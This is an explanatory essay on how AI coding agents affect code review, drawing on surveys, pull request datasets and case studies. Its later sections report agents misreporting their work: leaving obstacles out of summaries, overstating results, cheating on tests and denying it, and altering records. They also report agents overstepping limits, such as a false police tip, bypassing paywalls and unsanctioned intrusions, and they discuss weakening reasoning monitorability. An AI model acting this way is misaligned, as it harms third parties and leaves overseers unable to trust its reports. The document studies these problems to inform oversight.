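Company records show when people approved or commented on a change, but not whether reviewers felt they had understood it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers about this in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and received 2,590 usable survey responses there in July and August 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

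Most interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, because the researchers started with the people who had commented on the most pull requests. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Of those who answered the question, 62% said keeping up had been difficult over the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Compared with the time before authors used AI, 56% found keeping up harder and 22% found it easier.

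The table shows other comparisons with that earlier time. Each is based on answers from roughly 280 to 320 people, because the survey showed each respondent only some of the questions. The remaining respondents reported no change.

| Experience as a reviewer | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
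| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

The answers about thoroughness fit both large company studies. People were comparing their reviews with the reviews they wanted to do. Someone who used to spend 40 minutes reviewing a change and now spends an hour could still feel rushed if changes are three times as long. The review would then be recorded as slower and with more comments, even though each line received less attention.

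However, self-reports are weak evidence about how carefully people read. In the experiment on file order, most participants thought a bug's position hadn't affected them when it had. The survey also asks people to remember how things were before AI, and only about 9% of those who received the email gave a usable response. People frustrated with review may have been more willing to answer, but the responses aren't uniformly negative. Nearly half of respondents said poor descriptions had become less common, and the results for untested code were evenly split.

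A newer problem is that some authors can't explain their own code. One interviewee asked an author why they had chosen an approach, and the author said that the AI had done it and they had left it alone. Others corrected an agent through the author, who passed their comments to it and returned with another attempt. This moves work from the author to the reviewer, though the author still gets the credit for it in a count of pull requests.

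With coding agents, reviewers can also no longer save time by reading less closely when a colleague has a record of writing good code. One interviewee said that every pull request now has to be reviewed as closely as an intern's, because a reviewer can't tell how much attention the author paid to it. If other reviewers feel the same way, agents increase both the number of changes and the effort needed to review each one, which could help explain the longer reviews in Chen and Stratton's data.

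In the survey, 56% of respondents found review more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Some of the pressure on reviewers comes from colleagues. One interviewee said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review." Most respondents (62%) also said that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Respondents were divided on whether review still helped them understand the codebase.

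For 71%, review had moved towards larger questions, such as whether the design was right. This could be an improvement if AI has already dealt with the small problems, but interviewees also said the shift happened because they had too much code to examine in detail. Some design discussion has also moved to review because authors can now build something before they talk to anyone about it. Reviewers then have to question basic decisions after the work is finished.

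Newman and colleagues found that using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty handling the volume. This held for whether and how often people used it, and for whether and how often they saw AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. This doesn't mean that AI made things worse, because the interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to try it.

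Most survey respondents thought AI had helped them review, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% saying it had made them faster. A faster reviewer can still fall behind if the queue also grows faster. And 46% said that, at least half the time they relied on AI, they later worried that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves. The survey can't establish how accurate AI reviewers are.

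Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of code authors who didn't address their comments, while survey respondents said that both problems had become less common. The researchers suggest that people who review a lot may encounter these problems more often. Some interviewees also worked on older code, where people reported that AI was less precise. A company-wide average can therefore look tolerable even when the few people who review the most have a much worse time.

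Respondents favoured moving work back to the author. Their top-ranked use of AI in review was having authors run it on their own changes before asking a colleague to look. The most popular other measures were expecting authors to review their own work first and telling reviewers what a change was meant to achieve. These rankings reflect what people found helpful, and nobody measured whether the practices caught more defects or saved time overall. Only 18% of respondents had used limits on pull request size or seen them used, although oversized changes were the most common problem in the survey.

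## How do open-source projects review agents' changes?

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes to it. The maintainers, who decide what to merge, are often volunteers. The firms Chen and Stratton studied moved staff from writing code to reviewing it when the review queue grew, but a project run by volunteers can't do that. The author of a change may also be a stranger who never comes back to fix it. Anyone can read the review records, so researchers can compare thousands of projects.

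### Cheap to send, expensive to review

Outsiders who wanted to add a feature to an open-source project used to have to learn enough of its code to write the feature themselves, which put most people off. Agents have removed much of that effort. The blog post *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) reports that some projects now refuse all outside contributions, while others are quick to ban people who send bad ones. GitHub has also begun letting maintainers limit or switch off pull requests.

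*CHIA* (2026) gives a rare figure for how long it takes to check an agent's work before submitting it. The researchers used agents to fix reported problems in CIRCT, an open-source project for hardware compilers. For each problem, a graduate student new to CIRCT spent about an hour checking the changes, which the maintainers would otherwise have to do, and ten more minutes preparing the pull request.

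*[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposed policy for a large compiler project, borrows the writer Nadia Eghbal's term "extractive" for a contribution that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project. By this definition, even correct code can be extractive if it is long and few people need it.

Maintainers have also lost a quick way to screen strangers' work. In *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code*, a maintainer of the package collection for the OCaml programming language says he used to get a feel for a new package by browsing its source, but every package now arrives with "confidently verbose reams of text", whether or not its author took care. In *AI/LLM tool policy*, Rouault (2026) decided in April to stop reviewing AI-written requests to GDAL, a library for map data, because of the mental strain.

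### Pull requests in the AIDev dataset

Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced AIDev, the first large collection of agents' pull requests, in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). They searched GitHub for marks that five agents leave, such as a branch name starting with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author. By June 22, 2025, they had found 456,535 pull requests from 47,303 developers. OpenAI's Codex had opened 90% of them in less than two months. One developer opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, nearly as many as the 176 they had opened without one in three years.

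Only 7,122 of the requests went to projects with at least 500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Maintainers of these popular projects accepted agents' requests less often than people's, but merged Codex's requests faster. Li and colleagues thought the speed might mean that review was efficient or that it wasn't thorough.

Most of the 2026 studies use a later selection of 33,596 pull requests by agents, from projects with more than 100 stars. Dao and colleagues used nearly the same set. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) added 4,027 pull requests by people in 810 of the same projects. All of these pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they show what agents could do then.

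| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 |

Most of these changes are short, so we can learn little from the data about reviewing several days of an agent's work. Any average across the agents also mostly reflects Codex. Projects merged 71% of all the agents' pull requests, but only 51% of those from the other four agents combined.

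Published acceptance rates also depend on which pull requests researchers leave out. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counts only closed requests and gives an acceptance rate of 76.8% for agents, compared with 82.8% for people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also counts only closed requests, but only from projects with at least 500 stars, and its figures give 61% for agents. The second rate may be lower because more popular projects are stricter, or because they get more requests from strangers.

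*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that projects merged 57.7% of the successful pull requests within six minutes of opening. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for those that received a review or comment, including from a bot or the pull request's own author.

Many of the fast merges are probably developers accepting work from their own agents. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that "same_user" was true of 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's. The term presumably means that the submitter also merged the request, which outsiders don't have permission to do. If so, most of the agents' merged requests in AIDev came from project members, and the data are much weaker evidence about requests from outsiders.

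### How often a person reviews the change

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded human review on 84% of agents' pull requests. Much of this is due to which projects use agents, rather than to people neglecting agents' code. When the researchers compared pull requests within the same projects, 30% of agents' requests had a human reviewer, compared with 31% of people's.

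| Recorded reviewers | Agents' requests, all projects | Agents' requests, shared projects | People's requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| AI and a person | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| A person only | 4% | 6% | 17% |

The content of people's comments differed more. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on people's requests. Excluding these instructions and any commands to other automated systems, people wrote 43 comments per 100 agents' requests and 74 per 100 people's requests. Both counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

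The lower count doesn't prove that people read agents' code less carefully, since someone who tells an agent to fix a mistake may have found it by reading every line. But a researcher who counts every human comment as review will overestimate how much people evaluate agents' code.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when people do discuss AI-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 19,450 comments on particular lines in 3,177 pull requests from agents, or about six comments per request. Besides whether the code worked, reviewers often commented on documentation, code organisation, style, testing and security.

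### Why projects reject larger changes

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' merged and unmerged pull requests. The unmerged ones tended to be larger, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Cliff's delta, which measures how far one group tends to exceed another, was 0.17 for changed lines. This means that a randomly chosen unmerged request would be larger than a randomly chosen merged one a little less than 60% of the time. Failed automated checks separated the groups better, with a delta of 0.24.

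Codex's requests were short and usually successful, but they don't seem to account for all of the difference in size. According to Farrag's summary, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found the same after controlling for the agent and for reviewers' engagement. In its models, getting at least one review was the factor most strongly correlated with merging.

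Some measures of size do not show this pattern. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found no significant relationship between merging and the number of files or directories changed. Each extra commit (a saved set of edits) was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging. But commits also accumulate when reviewers keep asking for corrections, so a high number may result from a difficult review. The statistical model also left out the number of lines changed.

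A project may reject a large change because the code is bad, nobody has time to review it, or its maintainers don't want it. Ehsani and colleagues looked for the main reason each of 600 pull requests was rejected. In 38% of them, no person meaningfully engaged with the request before it closed. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed automated checks. Only about 6% were rejected because the code was incorrect or incomplete in some other way.

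That 6% doesn't measure how much of the code was bad, because nobody had properly examined the largest group. Some maintainers may have ignored requests that looked poor at a glance. The reasons also overlap for large changes. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". The researchers counted this as an unwanted feature, though the maintainer was complaining about how long the review would take.

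All three reasons are more likely to apply to a large change. The last is more likely because a large change probably contains more design decisions that nobody at the project has agreed to. A lower merge rate for large changes therefore doesn't measure how much worse their code is.

The public record is also missing some of the rejected work. Ehsani and colleagues selected 600 pull requests, but 38 had disappeared before they could read them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) collected requests that maintainers had called AI slop, and seven disappeared before anyone could classify them. Others may have disappeared before the collection began.

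### Looking beyond the changed lines

A reviewer can understand every line of a diff and still not know whether it duplicates something elsewhere in the project. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent changed the documentation of Phoenix, an open-source tool, to explain one way of running evaluations. A reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used another function, which was in a file the agent hadn't touched.

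Comments mention outside code more often in larger projects, but most of the increase is between small projects, with under about 300 code files, and mid-sized ones, with up to about 3,000. The estimates for larger projects are too imprecise to show a trend. The overall increase is modest. If 6.5% of comments in a 300-file project mentioned outside code, Farrag's model would predict about 8.6% in a 3,000-file project.

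A bigger project also contains more names that a comment could match by accident. Farrag used unrelated names from projects of similar size to estimate how often this happened, and found that chance matches didn't explain the increase.

The comments cover only part of a reviewer's work. A reviewer might open ten other files, find nothing wrong and write nothing. The effort of checking the surrounding code could therefore grow much faster than the number of comments about it, but these records don't show whether it does.

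### After merging

Kraishan followed 26,283 merged requests for 90 days, searching later commits to each request's most-changed file for messages that indicated a revert. A revert might undo a different change to the same file, so the revert rates are more useful for comparing authors than for estimating how often a request fails.

Reverts followed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to people's rate to distinguish from it. Whether AI wrote the code therefore predicts reverts poorly, since the agents differed more from each other than they did, on average, from people.

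Codex had the fewest reverts even though only 5.4% of its pull requests had review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Review may still be useful, since Codex may have had fewer reverts because developers gave it easier tasks, checked its work before opening the pull request, or noticed fewer of its faults.

Files changed by Claude Code had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for files changed by people. But Claude Code's changes were much longer, and at each group's median length, both rates work out to between two and three later commits per change. As with the Cisco data, dividing by the number of lines makes large changes look better.

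Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the program. The search found at least one in 2.9% of agents' requests and 4.6% of people's, but in 9.5% of Claude Code's. A match doesn't prove there is a vulnerability, and the search would miss flaws that depend on how several parts of the program interact. Longer changes also have more lines in which a pattern can appear, and the difference per line between people and each agent was negligible. Size may also explain why Claude Code's requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents.

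*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) looks for bugs more directly. It compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects, and checks which introduced bugs. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The data run to November 2025, a few months later than Kraishan's.

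Both comparisons cover only merged code. In the Python projects, maintainers had merged 90% of Codex's closed requests and 38% of Devin's, so Devin's merged work had been filtered much more heavily. The results are reassuring about the short changes that projects accept, but they can't show what would happen if projects accepted the rest.

### OCaml's 13,000-line pull request

In November 2025, Joel Reymont, a developer who doesn't specialise in compilers, sent the OCaml project more than 13,000 lines of AI-written code that let programmers use standard debugging tools on compiled OCaml programs. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont says that Claude Code wrote most of it over several days, while Codex reviewed it and wrote roughly the last tenth. Reymont directed them without writing any code.

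The project's developers had raised concerns before the request arrived. In an earlier thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, Reymont called the planned change "massive" but thought it would be fun to review. One reply advised presenting the design to experts before spending more time on it. Another said developers were already building the same feature in OxCaml, a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street, and suggested helping them.

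Reymont reported that all the tests passed, claimed to understand the implementation, and promised to deal with any problems. But some files named a Jane Street developer as their author. When asked why, Reymont replied, in a comment quoted by stein (2025), "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* summarizes his concerns as copyright, the lack of prior design discussion, future maintenance and the parallel work in OxCaml. The project had also been short of reviewers for years, and no maintainer was willing to take on the change. At 200 lines an hour, reading it once would take 65 hours.

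None of these reasons is a bug in the debugger. The code might have been good, but nobody wanted to spend the time it would have taken to find out. The wrong author's name may also have made reviewing it seem less worthwhile, because it suggested that Reymont had accepted at least some of the agent's decisions without checking them.

Reymont thought the deeper problem was the order of work. Open-source projects want to discuss a large feature before anyone builds it, while Reymont found it most efficient to give an agent brief instructions and review the result. A maintainer Reymont quotes also considered the two processes incompatible, and partly blamed OCaml's lack of a clear policy on AI contributions. Building first saves time for the person using the agent, but if the design is wrong, reviewers find out only after they have 13,000 lines to read.

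OCaml has since adopted a policy that rejects "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand". In a later forum thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a project member prefers to judge contributions by their quality and require people to disclose AI use, because hunting for hidden AI use would be exhausting. Another participant objects that judging quality still requires maintainers to review work that took far less effort to produce.

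## What can inspecting finished work not reveal?

Anyone who opened the files in the OCaml request could see the wrong author's name, but not why the agent had put it there. Even Reymont couldn't explain it. A patient reviewer might have found most of the bugs by reading the code, but couldn't have learned the agent's reason that way.

The online shop could have the same problem. The two files that apply the discount differently, one before tax and one after, are both in the diff, so a reviewer who compares them will see the conflict. But if the agent sent order confirmations to forty real customers while testing the checkout, those emails wouldn't be in the diff, and the reviewer wouldn't find them however slowly they read it.

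Lijo's model of checking time, in which the chance of not having found a defect falls exponentially, can be extended to include this limit. Let v be the share of problems that leave a trace in the material the reviewer has, and κ the average time needed to find one that does. After t hours, the expected detection rate is

v × (1 − e^(−t/κ))

In an invented example where v is 80% and κ is one hour, a one-hour review finds 51% of the problems, a three-hour review finds 76%, and a ten-hour review finds 80%, after which more time adds almost nothing. In practice, v would be hard to measure, because researchers would have to count problems that their reviewers couldn't see. A reviewer can raise v only by getting more material, such as a log or a second run of the task, which also takes time to examine.

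### What the agent leaves out of its summary

Suppose the shop's agent needs a table of Canadian tax rates, can't find the file, and types in a flat 5%. The code runs, and the 5% looks like any other number in the diff. A reviewer could check the rate in a couple of minutes, but has no particular reason to pick it out of 400 lines without knowing that the file was missing.

OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes omissions of this kind. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests the models can report obstacles when told to. But when the summary of a particular pull request mentions no obstacles, a reviewer still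 can't tell from the summary whether there were none or the agent left them out.

Agents also claim more than they achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch AI already knew how well the human method worked, which probably helped it judge the agents' claims. Someone who gives an agent an open research question has no such figure to compare with, and may have to rerun the experiments to find out whether the conclusion holds.

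*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents' descriptions of their pull requests don't match the code. It found a serious mismatch in 406 of 23,247 requests, or 1.7%. The most common type, at 45%, was a description that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Projects merged 28% of the mismatched requests, compared with 80% of the others, and took about 56 hours to merge them instead of 16. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, or these requests may have been worse in other ways.

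At a rate of 1.7%, someone who ships 40 pull requests a day, as Kun Chen does, would encounter such an error about every day and a half. The rate covers only the errors that are easiest to check, since the description and the diff are on the same page. In the tax example, a summary saying "adds Canadian tax rates" would match the code.

Asking the agent whether anything went wrong takes a minute, but the answer may be false. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

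A log of the agent's commands is better evidence. A program can pull out the failed commands and error messages, and the reviewer can check whether the summary mentions the important ones. That might take ten minutes for an afternoon of the agent's work. Reading the whole log takes far longer, as it did for the experts who annotated Who&When. The log should come from the system that runs the agent and be stored where the agent can't edit it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change.

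Before relying on an agent's summaries, a team can also test the agent by removing a file that a task needs and checking whether it reports that the file is missing. Each trial takes a few minutes to set up. Twenty trials would give the team a rough idea of how often to expect omissions, but not whether a particular summary contains one.

### Actions that aren't in the diff

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a page about the case, the model found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*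 (2026) quotes the tip and explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, nearly twelve weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

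The task was to do something on a webpage, and the model filled in a form correctly, so a person who judged this run by its result could easily have approved it. But the run harmed people who had no part in the task and would never see its output.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. A manager who asks an agent for a table of figures can't tell from the table whether the agent paid for the data or got around the paywall.

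In a more serious case, the finished work revealed even less. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Checking that the flag is correct doesn't show how the model got it.

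Finding an act like this doesn't undo it. The shop can reverse a bad code change because it controls the codebase and has kept the earlier version. The false tip was on someone else's system. Anthropic could tell the police to ignore it, but if a detective had spent two days on it in July, finding it in October would not have recovered that time. This is why the low-stakes condition also depends on how much harm a single action can do. In Philadelphia, a spam filter rather than a reviewer kept the harm small.

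Stopping the action requires a checkpoint before it happens or a restriction that makes it impossible. After these cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the meantime, it can't test how models behave on live websites. A company could instead have an agent ask permission before it submits any form, but then a person has to be available to answer, and that person may stop reading the forms after approving many harmless ones.

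To find actions that have already happened, a reviewer needs a record of what the agent sent to other computers. For one task, checking that record can take little work. A program lists the outside addresses the agent contacted, and the reviewer looks at the unfamiliar ones. But even a complete record covers only what the agent sent. To learn what happened to the tip afterwards, someone had to look in the police website's records.

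Searching old logs across a whole company takes much more work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 logs and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of logs from runs that also had internet access. It found these logs in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million logs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

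People could not have done that second step. The employees in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study spent about four minutes on each run. Even at that pace, reviewing 9.2 million logs would take about 600,000 hours, or roughly 300 years of full-time work. The January incident also shows that a log is of little use if nobody knows to include it in the search.

### Reasoning that was never written down

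A complete log would contain every action the agent took, but it might not explain why. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, including that models write out their reasoning when they solve hard problems. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect.

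Finished work may not reveal the reasoning behind it. Often this doesn't matter to a reviewer, because a sum or a thoroughly tested sorting function can be correct however the agent arrived at it. The reasoning matters more when the result depends on a judgment that nobody can test directly. Suppose an agent analyses 200 customer records to see whether a discount code increased sales, and leaves out 12 of them. The analysis is sound if the 12 were corrupted, but not if the agent left them out because they weakened the result. The final table and the command that removed the records could be identical in both cases.

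The reviewer can look at the 12 records, which might take half an hour and will often tell them enough. The reviewer can also ask the agent for a reason, but an explanation written afterwards may not describe what led to the choice. People's explanations can be unreliable in the same way, and a colleague's diff doesn't record their thoughts either. But a team usually knows a colleague's habits after a few years of working together, while an agent's habits may change with the next model.

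A more reliable test is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. The team could make two versions of the data, one in which the odd records weaken the result and one in which they strengthen it, and count how often the agent drops them. Because agents vary from run to run, telling a 30% rate from a 60% rate by the usual statistical standards takes about 40 runs of each version. If each run lasts six hours, testing one possible cause of one decision takes nearly 500 hours of agent time. A person would need only an hour or two to set up the test and read the counts, but few teams would do this for an ordinary pull request.

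Actions and outputs are still useful evidence when a system's reasoning is missing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence.

### Harm that builds up over many changes

Some harm comes only from many changes taken together. Suppose the shop's agents write a new function for displaying prices each time they need one, because they don't find the one that already exists. After a year the shop has sixty such functions, all correct. Then it starts selling in Japan, where prices have no decimals, and someone has to find and change all sixty. Each ten-line function was harmless by itself, and most reviewers never saw more than two or three of them.

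*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) measured a build-up of this kind. Like the company study, it used a difference-in-differences design, comparing 807 open-source projects that had started using Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, in which a program scans code for patterns that often cause trouble, rose by about 30%. A measure of code complexity rose by about 41%, and both stayed high. The researchers also estimated that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later development.

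Part of the increase in complexity probably came from having more code, and the projects adopted Cursor when its models were much weaker than today's. Complexity isn't always a fault either, since a program that handles the tax rules of thirty countries needs many conditions. The study is still good evidence that a codebase can get noticeably harder to work with while people keep accepting the individual changes. No sensible reviewer would reject a pull request for adding about 0.14% to complexity, but 250 such changes would raise it by 41%.

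This is the easiest of these problems to detect. A team can run the same analysis on its whole codebase every month and plot the totals, which takes some computer time and perhaps an hour of someone's attention. Deciding which warnings matter takes longer, and repairing the code may take weeks.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, is more concerned about what happens to the team. *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt to Cognitive Debt* (2026) builds on a 1985 argument by the computer scientist Peter Naur that a program is partly a theory in its developers' minds of what the program is for, how it meets that purpose and how they could change it. If agents write the code quickly and nobody forms that theory, the team accumulates what Storey calls cognitive debt, even if the code is tidy.

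Storey's main example is a team of students building a product for a course. Seven or eight weeks in, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code at first, but when Storey talked with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

One student team is weak evidence, and such teams struggled with their projects long before AI. The survey by Newman and colleagues somewhat supports the argument, because many reviewers had noticed authors who couldn't explain their own changes. An agent can explain unfamiliar code in seconds, so a team may need to remember less than it used to, though someone still has to judge whether the explanation is right, and the code may not contain the reason for a decision.

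Storey recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, and that teams record what they changed and why. The first recommendation is time-consuming, because fully understanding a change takes at least as long as reviewing it carefully.

Checking whether a team understands its system takes much less effort. Once a month, the team could pick one part of the system and ask someone to predict, without help from an agent, what would break if a certain function changed. They could then test the prediction by making the change in a copy. This might take two people an hour. Repeated wrong predictions would suggest a gap in the team's understanding that reading diffs could not reveal.

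### How much inspection still catches

Reading finished work is still useful, because many of agents' mistakes are visible in it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch presumably judged this mainly from the finished work. Reading can also catch faults in work that passes automated tests. Even the reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment, who were new to the code, found more than half of the defects in a small change.

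The share of problems that leave no trace also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that works in a copy of the codebase without internet access can't email customers or submit forms to the police. It might still leave things out of its summary, but a reviewer with the diff, the test output and a list of failed commands will probably have most of what matters, which seems good enough for the discount code.

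Many mistakes that get past the reviewer are easy to reverse. If the Canadian tax rate is wrong, a customer will probably complain, and the shop can correct the number and refund the difference. This reply is strong for faults that people notice quickly, but weaker for the emails to the forty customers, which nobody can take back, and for the customer analysis, where the shop might act on a false result for years without finding out.

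Changes also get harder to reverse over time. Removing a badly designed function the day after the merge takes a minute. Six months later, thirty other changes may depend on it, and someone has to work out which of them will break.

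## Can AI reviewers make up the shortfall?

An AI reviewer can read the online shop's 400-line diff in minutes, and fatigue won't make it skip the last file. OpenAI trained an early one, CriticGPT, in 2024 to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code, and the practice has since become common. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, reported by VentureBeat (Kerner, 2026), 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Most of these organisations still had people read the code, since 82% of all respondents said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code.

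An AI reviewer can comment on a change before a colleague reviews it, point the colleague to the riskiest parts, or approve the change on its own. Each use saves people a different part of the review work.

Having an AI reviewer comment first saves discussion and correction. If the AI notices that one file applies the discount before tax and another applies it after, the agent can fix this before the colleague opens the request. But the colleague still has to read 400 lines, and perhaps check some AI comments as well.

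Guidance from an AI saves reading time. If the AI marks the 60 lines that calculate the price and the colleague skims the rest, the careful reading takes 18 minutes instead of two hours, at 200 lines an hour. The colleague then depends on the AI having marked the right lines.

When an AI approves a change, no reviewer has to spend time on it and nobody has to wait for a reviewer to be free. But no colleague can then catch what the AI missed or learn how the checkout now works. In its survey, LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer Kerner reports, at 48%, was the person who requested the change, who may not have read any of it.

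### How many bugs review agents find

The best evidence on detection comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark from October 2026. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built it from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, so each change contains at least one known defect. Half of its 1,000 open-source tasks use a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the merge, and the other half use a bug that got past review. To trace the bugs that got past review, the researchers found the pull request that had last changed the lines altered by the later fix, then used an AI model to discard doubtful matches. They checked 40 bugs by hand and considered 37 valid. Another 800 tasks come from two large private codebases at one company.

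The review agent gets the proposed change, its description, and the project as it stood at the time. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity and succeeds if one of the top five matches the known bug. Three AI models decide by majority vote whether there is a match.

| Model | Found, of bugs caught before merge | Found, of bugs caught after merge | Findings per review | Cost per review |
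|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 6.3 | $2.97 |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall and took about ten minutes per review. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Anthropic has released stronger models since the test, so 72% is probably out of date. The benchmark can include only bugs that someone has found, so these percentages don't measure detection rates for all defects.

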